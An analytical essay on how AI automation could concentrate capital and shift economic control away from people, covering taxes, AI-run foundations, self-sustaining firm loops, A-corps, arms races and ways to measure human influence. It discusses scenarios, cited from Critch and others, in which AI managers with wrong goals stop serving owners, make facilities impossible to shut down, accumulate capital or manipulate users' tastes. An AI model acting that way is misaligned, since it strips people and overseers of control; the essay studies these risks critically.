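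But people don't all hold the same mix of assets. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of household-held public stock, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. Poorer Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect cheap houses to gain little value from automation, since such houses don't help anyone make chips or robots.

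If all American income arrived as dividends, divided the way stock is today, and the government redistributed none of it, the average household in the bottom half would receive 2 percent of the average income. The economy would have to grow fiftyfold before that household received what the average household gets today, which would take about 15 years at 30 percent annual growth. Even then, many families would get nothing, because 42 percent of Americans owned no stock in 2022.

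Trammell and Patel also worried that ordinary savers couldn't invest in private AI companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent recently. This worry is weaker now that Anthropic has gone public. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that index funds and 401(k) plans, the usual American workplace pensions, could soon hold the stock.

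Savers still missed most of the company's growth because private investors had already valued it at $965 billion in May. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell guessed that investing in the whole economy would keep getting easier in the long run.

### A tax that investors can't escape by moving

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They think it would have to be global, because full automation would make capital easier to move. A robot factory doesn't need a skilled workforce nearby, so its owner could build it almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or in space.

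Fast growth also makes it easier for investors to leave a country, because they can do so just by building their next machines elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she earns 5 percent a year and reinvests all her earnings in the other country, her capital there doubles in about eight years. If she earns 100 percent, it doubles in less than a year.

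The tax would also discourage saving, which would permanently slow growth in an economy that grows by building machines. In January 2026, Trammell added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue divided equally, would avoid this problem. It takes the same fraction of people's spending whether they spend now or in twenty years, so it gives them no reason to save less. But it leaves the machines with the same owners, so it could give everyone an income without giving them any say over production.

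### Albrecht's two objections

Albrecht objects that capital's share of income may rise without ever reaching 100 percent. People keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation and rewards savers for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value each year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete, and that savers might want another 3 percent for waiting. If the return on one more machine fell below 33 percent, accumulation would stop. Capital might then receive 70 or 80 percent of income and labor the rest.

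This is a good objection to treating a labor share of zero as inevitable, but obsolescence probably limits capital's share less than Albrecht suggests. An old chip loses value mainly because a new one does more for the same money, so each dollar saved also buys more computing. Even a capital share of 75 percent would produce enormous inequality if ownership stayed as it is.

Albrecht's other objection is that a tax on capital lowers workers' wages. Suppose savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax. If the government takes half of the return, they will build machines only where they can earn at least 10 percent before tax. Fewer machines meet that standard, so workers have less equipment and earn less.

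The loss can be large. On the grain island, with an elasticity of one and no wear on the machines, a 50 percent tax eventually shrinks the stock of machines by 68 percent and the harvest from 1,000 sacks to 630. The wage falls from 6 sacks to 3.8. Even if the government gives all the revenue to the workers, they end up with only 5 sacks each, one fewer than they would have had without the tax.

Albrecht points out that global coordination doesn't solve this, because savers can escape a worldwide tax by saving less. His argument is strongest during the transition, when most people still live on wages. It is much weaker at the end of the process, when someone with no property and a negligible wage has little to lose from slower accumulation and is better off receiving a share of output, even if output grows more slowly.

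Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax would be enough to support everyone in an economy this rich. He worries much more about Trammell and Patel's unstated assumption that people will remain the main owners of capital.

### What happened to the landed aristocrats?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge compares people who hope to live off an AI economy to the landowners of preindustrial Europe. Landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system. Since industry needed huge investments, they should have been able to buy their way into the new economy. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, even in many countries where nobody took their land by force.

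Millidge's explanation is that the most profitable capital changed from land to factories, railways and other things that landowners didn't understand. An industrialist knew far better than his landlord how much a site was worth to him, so he could rent it for less than he was willing to pay and reinvest the difference. Millidge expects independent AI agents to be in the industrialist's position in an AI economy, building up their own capital from gains that human investors fail to capture.

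The landowners could in principle have protected themselves by buying a small piece of everything. Millidge doubts that this works during an economic revolution, because most of the growth comes from companies that don't exist yet. A stock index mainly contains the companies that have already succeeded. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in Patel's interview with Trammell, thinks whether diversifying works depends on the industry. If AI turns out like electricity, most of the gains will go to the companies that use it, and an ordinary index fund will capture them. If it turns out like social media, a few platforms may keep the gains.

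Millidge also argues that even a small leak would eventually dilute the original owners almost completely. How long this takes depends on the size of the leak and how fast the economy grows. Suppose that people own all capital at first, and that each time the economy doubles, AI systems keep half of the gains on human capital and reinvest them. People's share of capital then falls by a quarter with each doubling and reaches 1 percent after 16 doublings. That takes about 42 years at 30 percent annual growth, but 375 years at 3 percent. If AI systems keep only 1 percent of the gains, people still own half of all capital after 138 doublings, which would take 365 years even at 30 percent growth.

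The historical comparison has a serious weakness, because the industrialists who overtook the landowners were also people. Wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can hold property, or if something holds it on their behalf and no person can take it back. Millidge himself thinks companies have little direct economic reason to build fully independent agents, and he recommends preventing AI systems from multiplying and supporting themselves.

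One commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another argues that people would keep most of the capital if their AI systems were truly loyal to them, just as the landowners would have done much better if a matching share of the industrialists had worked only to enrich them. The second objection is probably the best reply to Millidge, but it works only if people can make AI loyal without making it less competitive.

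### Could capital matter more than ever?

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine predicts that AI will further entrench existing powers, nearly the opposite of what Millidge predicts. It is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money today. An investor who can't judge mathematicians may hire the wrong one, and the best one may not want the job. If AI can replace workers, the investor can rent as many copies of the best system as he can afford. Wealthy people can then get the results they want much more reliably, while people without wealth lose their main source of bargaining power, their labor.

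Millidge predicts that the old owners' share of wealth would be diluted, while Laine predicts that they would become entrenched. Historically, new fortunes came from people whose ability the rich couldn't buy. If the rich can buy that ability, few human newcomers would make fortunes, which supports Laine. Dilution could then come mainly from capital that no person controls, so the outcome depends heavily on whether laws and contracts let such capital accumulate.

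Laine worries about inequality, but he mainly argues that society will have less reason to care about people once it no longer needs their work.

### Owners without a say

Even without AI, shareholders often have little control over the companies they own. Millidge notes that managers know far more about a business than its investors do, and that someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any of them. He expects the gap to widen when AI systems run the companies. People might therefore lose practical control long before they lose ownership.

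Some companies also separate shares from votes on purpose. In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) describes the company's five classes of shares and concludes that public investors provide money but don't make the decisions. Anthropic's board also has to weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. This may be a good arrangement for a company with dangerous technology, but it means that a saver can share in the profits from AI without gaining any influence over how the company develops it.

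In a more extreme example from Kulveit, a wealthy philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge, because people would be less reliable guardians of its mission. The foundation keeps the intellectual property from its discoveries and reinvests the proceeds. The philanthropist can no longer alter the foundation, even if he changes his mind. It breaks no rule and its AI systems do exactly what he asked, but no living person receives its income or decides what it does.

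| Arrangement | Who has the legal claim? | Who gets the income? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop run by its owner | The owner | The owner | The owner |
| Index fund | The savers, through the fund | The savers | Mostly company managers |
| Second island | The islanders | The islanders, but only a tenth of the harvest | AI systems |
| Kulveit's foundation | The foundation | The foundation | AI systems, within the founder's mission |

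Trammell and Patel's own reasoning implies that such a foundation could become very large, because the most patient savers eventually own nearly everything and a foundation never has to cover anyone's living expenses. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of all capital and grows by 35 percent a year, while everyone else's capital grows by 25 percent. After 60 years, it would own half of all capital. American law requires most foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would barely slow one that earned 40 percent.

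The loss to people in this example is only partial. The foundation serves a purpose that a person chose, and other people may benefit from its discoveries. A government could also dissolve it, at least while it was small. But the example shows that people could lose control of a large part of the economy without any AI system disobeying its instructions.

### Inequality among people and the loss of human control

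Kulveit's foundation wouldn't show up in the usual measures of inequality. If foundations like it owned 99 percent of all capital and people owned the remaining 1 percent in equal shares, the Gini coefficient for people's wealth would be zero. In the landlord's town, where one man owns all the land and receives all the income, the coefficient is close to one, but a person still controls the town's most valuable resource.

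Economists have good tools for studying the landlord's town. They can estimate how fast his fortune will grow and how a tax would affect it. The disempowerment literature is mainly about the foundations, where what matters is how much capital any person could redirect if they wanted to. Redistributing wealth among people doesn't increase that amount. To increase it, a government would have to take capital back from the foundations or change who runs them.

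The two problems are still connected, because wide ownership gives people some protection against losing control. If ten people own everything, they can end human control of the economy by handing their fortunes to AI-run foundations, while far more people would have to make that choice if there were millions of owners. This protection depends on owners being able to vote and to understand what they are voting on. Giving every worker in the landlord's town a plot of land would solve their problem, but the people on the second island already own their machines and need a way to instruct or replace the systems that run them.

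## Can an economy grow without serving human demand?

The AI systems on the second island reinvest nine tenths of every harvest, whether or not the islanders want them to. A skeptic might ask who would buy the output of all those machines. Firms produce things and build factories because they expect to sell what they make. On this view, claim 4, that production turns away from what people want, can't come true, because people are the only final customers.

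Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) contains a good version of this objection, although much of the essay imagines an economy in which it fails. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, but they still served people indirectly, as a firm that makes drill bits for mines does. Someone very rich could pay for a group of companies that served only each other, but Alexander can't see why anyone would want to.

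The objection is right that somebody has to want what an economy produces, but a firm's customers don't have to be people.

### How statisticians classify spending on AI

A baker's flour is an intermediate good, because she uses it up making bread. Her oven is an investment, because she will use it for years. The loaf that a family eats is final consumption. GDP includes the oven and the loaf but not the flour, since the price of the loaf already includes its cost.

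Spending on AI can count as investment, intermediate cost or consumption. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives examples. If a telephone company pays $100 for a custom AI program to handle customer service, the $100 is investment. If a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and then sells a program for $100, the $25 is an intermediate cost, and GDP rises by $100, not $125. Research on AI counts as investment, and a family's chatbot subscription counts as consumption.

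National accounts can therefore classify computing differently depending on who owns the hardware. Servers that an AI company buys are capital, while cloud computing that a company rents is an intermediate input (BEA, 2026).

The national accounts have no separate line for AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimate its contribution by adding up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade, since the United States imports much of the equipment. They estimate that AI spending accounted for about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

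These categories are poorly suited to testing claim 4. Under the European Union's accounting regulation, *(EU) No 549/2013* (2013), companies produce but can't consume, households consume, and governments supply goods and services for collective and individual consumption. Suppose an AI-run company filled a desert with computers to work on a problem that no person cares about. Statisticians would record the computers as investment, like the baker's oven. They classify a purchase as investment if the buyer will use it in production for more than a year, whether or not anybody will eventually benefit.

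### Three firms that mostly sell to each other

Imagine a chip maker, a power firm and a data-center firm that have no employees, because AI systems and robots do all the work. Each firm sells to the other two. The chip maker sells chips, the power firm sells electricity, and the data-center firm sells software that the buyers use for years. The data-center firm also sells AI services to households, which own all the shares in the three firms and live on the dividends. In the first year, the firms' accounts look like this, in millions of dollars.

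| Firm | Sales to the other two | Sales to households | Electricity bought | Profit | Spent on chips and software | Dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 50 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Power firm | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Data-center firm | 50 | 100 | 10 | 140 | 40 | 100 |

GDP is 200, made up of 100 in household consumption and 100 in investment. The electricity is an intermediate good, so it doesn't count separately.

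Now suppose the firms trade 50 percent more with each other every year, while sales to households and dividends both stay at 100. Ignoring wear, they can do this if each dollar of new equipment raises yearly output by 50 cents, as it did on the island.

| Year | Investment | Sales to households | GDP | Households' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 759 | 100 | 859 | 12% |
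| 10 | 5,767 | 100 | 5,867 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 332,526 | 100 | 332,626 | 0.03% |

By year ten the economy is growing by almost 50 percent a year, and households are buying no more than they did at the start. Every firm has paying customers throughout, and the firms' payments to each other balance, so they don't need any extra money from households. Flat household spending therefore wouldn't stop an economy like this from growing.

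Whether this growth serves people depends on who has a claim on the profits. In year ten the firms earn 5,867 and pay out 100. If the households can withdraw the rest whenever they like, the loop is a very large savings plan, as on the first island. They couldn't spend it all on food immediately, because chip factories can't produce it, but the robots could start building greenhouses.

Shareholders also have some protection against managers who never mean to pay out more. To an investor who accepts a return of 5 percent a year, a permanent dividend of 100 a year is worth 2,000. By year ten, the firms will have spent more than 11,000 on chips and software. Someone could buy all the shares for a little over 2,000, order the managers to pay out more, and make a large profit. This is a strong reason to expect companies to serve their owners eventually. The protection fails if the shares carry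 no votes, if the managers can ignore the votes, or if nobody can buy the shares.

The American economy doesn't look like this loop yet. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while consumer spending grew at 3.8 percent. Those are first estimates, and BEA later raised its estimate of overall growth to 4.3 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, attributes the growth in consumption to rising share prices. If he is right, people hold claims on the AI boom and are already spending some of the gains.

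Baker also finds that AI is taking resources from other kinds of investment. Spending on buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025, and prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Any large investment boom would likely have similar effects, so this is only weak evidence that demand is coming to depend less on people.

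### Would the owners ever collect?

Owners might let the loop run forever because they have nothing else to buy. Alexander imagines an economy so large compared with its few billion consumers that it ends up shipping glacier water from Pluto to the very rich. An owner who doesn't want such luxuries may leave the money invested. Endless reinvestment of this kind requires no change in the law and no disobedient AI, and the owners can end it whenever they think of something they want.

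Firms that give some of their profits to households grow more slowly than firms that reinvest everything, but the gap is small at first. Suppose one group of firms reinvests all its profits and grows by 50 percent a year, while another gives households 5 percent of its profits and grows by 47.5 percent. After ten years the second group is only about 15 percent smaller than the first, but after a century it is less than a fifth as large. Competition therefore leaves plenty of room for human consumption in the first few decades, but over centuries the firms that pay households nothing could come to dominate unless governments or treaties restrain them.

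*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a short story that shows how owners could lose the ability to collect. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and it gradually replaces the managers. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then prefer to trade with each other because they can close deals faster. They become a "production web" that needs no input from outside.

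At first, the web sells cheap goods to everyone, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country. Later, even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time the boards are sure, people depend on the web for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well protected to shut down.

This scenario requires extremely capable technology, though no new legal rights for AI. Machines would have to do every step, from mining to repairing power stations. If production still depended on one kind of valve from a factory run by people, the factory's owners could refuse to sell it.

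The story is weakest where the companies stop working for their shareholders. A company with loyal AI managers could automate just as fully, join the same trades and reinvest just as much, and still pay its owners when they asked. Competition explains why it would reinvest, but not why it would stop investing on its owners' behalf. Critch and Russell explain this by assuming that the AI managers learned their goals by imitating human executives, so they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The story therefore depends on AI systems with the wrong goals, as well as on owners who no longer understand what their companies are doing.

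Governments could require human approval for major business decisions. In a story in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), several governments do this, and other countries immediately offer the companies tax incentives to move. Those countries want the companies because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. A country could still protect its citizens' claims on the profits of companies that leave, but it would have to enforce those claims abroad.

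### Could a closed loop form by accident?

Alexander describes one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading until they had covered the universe in steel and robots, without anyone wanting either.

This example leaves out most of what the companies would need. The steel company also has to pay for land, ore and electricity, and the people who sell those things may not want a mining robot. Alexander concedes that a real economy is vastly more complicated and that he doesn't know whether such a loop could form. His real-life example is two pricing programs that kept responding to each other until a book about fly genetics was listed at more than $20 million. The programs could raise the price without anyone having to buy the book, and they didn't draw any resources into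 making more copies, so a loop like this is much easier to create by accident than a loop of production.

Gradual drift seems more plausible. A long chain of companies may connect a mine to a family's kitchen, and each may slightly misjudge what the next one needs. If the chain has a hundred companies and each gets 99 percent of the next one's needs right, the first company's work is only 37 percent aligned with what the family wants. If each gets 95 percent right, the figure is below 1 percent.

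Errors multiply like this only if nobody corrects them. When an oven doesn't work, the household returns it, the shop complains to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer changes its supplier. This works well when households are the main source of revenue. In year 20 of the three-firm example, households buy 0.03 percent of what the economy produces, so a manager could ignore all their complaints without much effect on profits.

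### AI systems with money of their own

Kulveit argues that if AI systems own capital and spend it on goals of their own, economists should count the spending as consumption. By that definition, spending on the desert full of computers is final demand, and the AI system that buys them is the customer the skeptic thought was missing. The system only has to control money and keep spending it on a goal, whether or not it is conscious or enjoys anything.

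The law is currently an obstacle to AI systems running companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite Delaware law, which governs many large American companies and requires directors to be natural persons. To make AI systems easier to govern, they propose a new legal entity run by AI systems, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of losing these resources could deter an A-corp from breaking the law.

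Requiring identifiable people to own every A-corp is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't guarantee that an A-corp's spending serves a person. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its top AI managers, because these managers would share control only with systems that had the same goals. The managers could buy things the owner didn't want and record the cost as a business expense. The owner could stop them only if she had the power to replace them and could recognize which expenses were for the business.

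Robots with full legal personhood would have no owners. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional scenario in which people make friends with their household robots and come to see owning them as slavery. Some countries give robots the same rights as people. By 2030 robots are the main producers and consumers, and industries in which robots serve robots dominate the stock market. Farmland then becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and people starve.

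Such a large legal change would probably take far longer than in the story, but the motive is believable. Voters might give robots property because they think it is fair, whereas the rest of the disempowerment argument relies on commercial pressures. Afterward, no owner could take the property back, since the robots would own themselves, and a legislature could do so only by revoking rights it had granted.

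How much this matters depends on how much wealth AI systems hold. Alexander points out that a nonhuman agent with 0.1 percent of the money steers only about 0.1 percent of the economy. But that share can grow if the agent saves more than people do, as it did for Kulveit's foundation.

### Agents that shop for people

An AI agent can also shop for a user through an account that the user connects. The user owns the money and the goods, and can disconnect the account at any time. Statisticians would still count the purchases as household consumption. Because the agent acts for the user, its purchases aren't independent demand, however many decisions it makes.

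Delegating shopping to AI agents could still change what companies produce, because sellers would try to appeal to the agents. If agents choose hotels mainly from written descriptions, a hotel may gain more by improving its description than by replacing its mattresses. Guests would notice bad mattresses and tell their agents to book elsewhere. They are much less likely to notice that an agent has chosen a poor insurance policy or pension fund, since even careful people find these hard to judge. Delegation is therefore most likely to weaken human influence over products whose quality buyers can't easily check.

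### Governments that buy for power

Governments can already own property, and they can pay for it with taxes instead of sales revenue. They also buy many things that no household would choose to buy. A missile adds to GDP whether or not the taxpayers who paid for it feel safer. According to Baker, the war with Iran is causing American military spending to grow at double-digit rates.

AI could make military demand much larger. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robots let countries produce nearly everything at home. Trade then gives them less reason to keep the peace, so each country prepares for war, and its preparations alarm the others. AI systems gradually come to control military drones, because people can't direct tens of millions of them at once.

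An arms race can absorb almost any amount of output because two countries can't both have the larger fleet, whereas people eventually have enough bread. Suppose each country has an output of 1,000 and spends 50 on its military, leaving 950 for its citizens. If both economies grow tenfold and both governments put all of the extra output into drones, each spends 9,050 on its military. Citizens still live on 950, and neither country is any stronger compared with its rival.

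This is probably the most realistic way for production to stop serving what most people want, because it requires no new kind of legal person and no AI system that disobeys its owner. The demand would still come from people, at least until leaders let AI systems decide how many drones to build. Citizens could vote to stop, but a country that disarmed alone would be vulnerable to the other. They would need an agreement that both governments could verify, and they would need it before their governments stopped depending on their work and votes.

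## Should economic disempowerment be measured by welfare or by influence?

When the two countries spend all their growth on drones, their citizens' standard of living stays the same, but the share of output they live on falls from 95 percent to 9.5 percent. Economists usually judge such a change by welfare, which rises when people can satisfy more of their preferences, whatever share of the economy they direct. By that standard the citizens are no worse off, although they could have been about ten times richer. Kulveit and colleagues judge relative disempowerment by influence, and the citizens have lost a great deal of it.

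Measures of welfare and influence differ most when people gain a lot but direct little of the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while human consumption grows from 70 to 700, and the population stays the same. People are ten times richer, but the share of output they consume has fallen from 70 percent to 7 percent.

### Buying as a kind of voting

Consumer sovereignty, the idea that what consumers choose to buy determines what firms produce, connects welfare with influence. The economist William Hutt named it in the 1930s. He thought economists could judge production only by how well it responds to consumers' will. The blogger DBx (2019) reprints his passage on this in *Quotation of the Day*.

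Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt gave consumers' welfare only passing attention and mainly asked who should hold power in a free society. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*, adds that Hutt treated consumer sovereignty as an ideal and defended it on grounds of liberty. Economists who follow Hutt therefore have their own reason to care about influence.

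The idea grew out of an older comparison between buying and voting. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, the American economist Frank Fetter wrote in 1905 that in a market "every penny gives a right of vote", and Lionel Robbins later likened markets to an election with proportional representation.

Markets divide goods in proportion to spending, so buyers with 7 percent of the money still get 7 percent of the goods. In a majority vote, a group with 70 percent of the votes always wins, and a group with 7 percent can lose every time. A falling share therefore hurts people much less as shoppers than as shareholders, who can't replace a company's board with 7 percent of its votes.

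### What the welfare measures count

GDP is a poor measure of welfare because it counts output no matter who it is for. In the example, GDP rises a hundredfold while human consumption rises only tenfold. GDP also values things at their price, which may be far below what they are worth to the buyer. Suppose a student would pay up to $500 a year for an AI tutor that costs $20 a year. Her consumer surplus, the difference between what she would pay and what she does pay, is $480. If the tutor becomes free, GDP falls by $20, but her surplus rises to $500.

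Real consumption, or spending adjusted for prices, comes closer to measuring welfare. But the adjustment is difficult if some prices rise enormously and others don't. Economists can then use equivalent variation, the change in income at the old prices that would have made someone as well off as the actual change did.

None of these measures includes the share of the economy that people direct.

### Has anything been lost?

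The argument for measuring disempowerment by welfare is that nobody is poorer if everyone's consumption has risen, and people don't need a particular share of output. Belgians consume well under 1 percent of world output, and they wouldn't benefit if the rest of the world shrank. Protecting the 70 percent share could also leave people with less. If it held growth back so that the economy reached only 500 instead of 10,000, they would consume 350 instead of 700. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally, in which case some of the other 9,300 could be doing good without serving any person.

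This argument is strong if the 700 buys ten times as much of everything. But people also compete with the rest of the economy for land and other things in fixed supply. Suppose 70 and 700 are amounts of money, and everyone, including the AI operations, spends the same fraction $a$ of their budget on land. The economy now spends a hundred times as much on the same land, so land costs a hundred times as much. If other prices stay the same, people get ten times as much of everything else but only a tenth of the land. With a standard formula for preferences, their welfare changes by a factor of

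$$0.1^{a} \times 10^{1-a} = 10^{1-2a}$$

| Spending on land | Equally good income at the old prices | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 442 | +372 |
| 30% | 176 | +106 |
| 50% | 70 | 0 |
| 70% | 28 | −42 |

If people spend half their budget on land, having ten times as much money makes them no better off. Their share of the economy matters because it determines their share of the land. But equivalent variation already includes this loss, so competition for land is a reason to measure welfare carefully rather than to reject it as the standard.

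A high income may also be insecure. People who direct 7 percent of the economy may find it harder to defend what they have. Suppose that each year there is a risk $h$ that consumption falls permanently from 700 to 7, a tenth of where people started. Suppose also that every tenfold rise or fall in consumption matters equally, and that people discount the future at a yearly rate $\delta$. Compared with a secure 70, the value of the new economy is then

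$$\frac{\delta-h}{\delta(\delta+h)}$$

With a discount rate of 2 percent, people should prefer the new economy only if the yearly risk is below 2 percent. If the risk is 5 percent a year, they should refuse, even though they could expect about twenty years of plenty first. A measure of lifetime welfare would include this risk, but nobody knows how large it is. Measures of influence could help economists estimate it.

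Some people also value deciding for themselves, regardless of what they consume. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the research organization RAND, the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls agency "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". People on the two islands that saved 90 percent of their harvests ate the same amounts for ten years, but only those on the first island could have chosen otherwise. Someone who values that choice for its own sake would say people on the second island were worse off from the first year.

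Economists can count influence as part of welfare too, because wanting to decide for oneself is a preference. But its value is hard to measure, because nobody can buy collective influence individually. Suppose a million savers can each earn an extra $1,000 a year by giving an AI system permanent control of their money. Each saver who accepts slightly weakens human control of the economy, a loss equivalent to one cent for every saver. Accepting is worthwhile for each of them, so they all do it. Each then gains $1,000 but loses influence worth $10,000. An economist who looked only at their choices would conclude that they didn't care about influence.

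### When AI changes what people want

Preference satisfaction is a much less useful measure if the economy also changes people's preferences. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that nobody can defend production as a way to satisfy wants if production also creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. If the man had cultivated the demons himself, he might be better off with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith thought advertising and people's wish to keep up with their neighbors created wants in this way, and concluded that a richer society may have no more welfare than a poorer one.

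Hayek's *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Apart from a few wants such as food and shelter, people learn what they want from others, and the fact that somebody had to write novels first doesn't make a love of them worthless. Hayek also argued that no single producer can determine what consumers want, since each is only one influence among many.

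Hayek's first point is right, but AI could make his second much weaker. An AI assistant might talk to someone every day, learn what persuades her and choose what she buys, which would give it more influence over her than any advertiser had over a customer in 1961.

The land example shows how much this could matter. The households in it spend half their budget on land and are no better off with an income of 700 than with 70. Suppose their AI assistants persuade them to care less about gardens and space, so that they spend only 10 percent on land, and that they are too small a part of the market to change its price much. Judged by their new tastes, they are as well off as if their income had risen from 70 to 442 at the old prices, but judged by their old tastes, it is as if their income had fallen to 42.

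The definition of equivalent variation does not specify which preferences to use. Economists could use the preferences people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them, but someone would have to decide which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.

Some people already let AI shape very personal choices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for decisions that depended on the user's values, which users appeared to follow word for word. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, although the researchers don't know why. The study is about individuals, so it is only indirect evidence about the economy.

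Researchers could avoid the problem of changing tastes by measuring what people are able to get. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. Persuading a family not to want a garden doesn't raise the family's power by this measure, because it still can't have one. But someone has to choose which goals to include and how much each counts. The paper also doesn't examine people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which is a large part of economic power.

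Welfare measures can therefore account for scarce land and, in principle, insecurity. They are much less reliable when AI changes people's tastes or when people give up control that no individual could have kept by acting alone. In those cases, researchers need to measure influence directly.

### Three proposed measures of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labor and capital), the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

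AI's share of GDP would separate AI's income from income earned by buildings, older machines and market power, whereas a falling labor share doesn't show which of these gained. But it doesn't distinguish AI systems that work for an index fund from those that run a foundation nobody can alter. It could also fall while AI did more of the work, just as the village's automatic ovens earned nothing once there were too many of them. Neither a high nor a low share would therefore settle whether the disempowerment account is right.

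Counting the decisions AI systems make is a more direct test of claim 3, that decisions pass from people to AI systems. But it is hard to tell who made a decision. If a manager signs whatever the AI system recommends, the company can still report that people make all its decisions.

How often managers override the system doesn't settle this either. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are bad. An attentive manager rejects 90 of the bad ones. A careless manager rejects 90 at random, and on average only about one of them is bad. Both override 0.9 percent of the recommendations. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing whether overseers flag examples that they should. A commenter replies that such tests mostly catch the failures testers expect. They could miss an organization that notices a problem but responds slowly or fears legal liability.

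Even so, this test could produce good evidence against the theory. Claim 3 would look doubtful for companies that had used AI heavily for years if their managers still caught most of the planted errors and the managers' rejections took effect.

Unsupervised spending is easier to count, but the total is more likely to mislead. An AI trader that buys and resells the same $1 million of shares a thousand times adds $1 billion to it. Advertising software already buys space without anyone approving each purchase, but a person sets the budget and can cut it at any time. A better measure would be the amount of money that AI systems control and no person could take back. If that amount stayed near zero even after AI did most work, that would be strong evidence against the more extreme versions of disempowerment.

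### Counting coalitions and checking shortlists

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, to measure control over those decisions more precisely. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

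On a board of five that decides by majority, any three directors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace directors.

| AI systems on the board | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI director removes six of the ten ways people could decide by themselves, although people still hold 80 percent of the votes. Even where the law requires human directors, a human director who always follows an AI system's advice has much the same effect.

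The model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, is a less useful warning sign. A human dictator would also fit this description, so researchers need to know who is in the coalition. The method suits boards and legislatures better than markets, where outcomes result from millions of separate purchases rather than votes.

People can also lose influence while keeping all the votes, if AI systems choose the options they vote on. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and Boudreaux describes it as practically invisible. Researchers could test this part of the theory, although a theory that predicts an invisible loss is hard to refute. For example, an AI system could narrow fifty suppliers to three while a separate group of buyers examines all fifty with plenty of time. If the second group prefers an excluded supplier in 2 percent of cases, the shortlist does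 little harm, but if it does so in 40 percent, the system is making much of the decision.

Other attempts mostly measure how much people use AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator is enough and combines several, including corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024), adoption by firms, the number of robots and electricity use by data centers. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators for the economy, culture and society. All these numbers could rise whether people were gaining or losing control. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, a programmer who lets AI write all her code isn't necessarily disempowered and may be able to build things she couldn't before.

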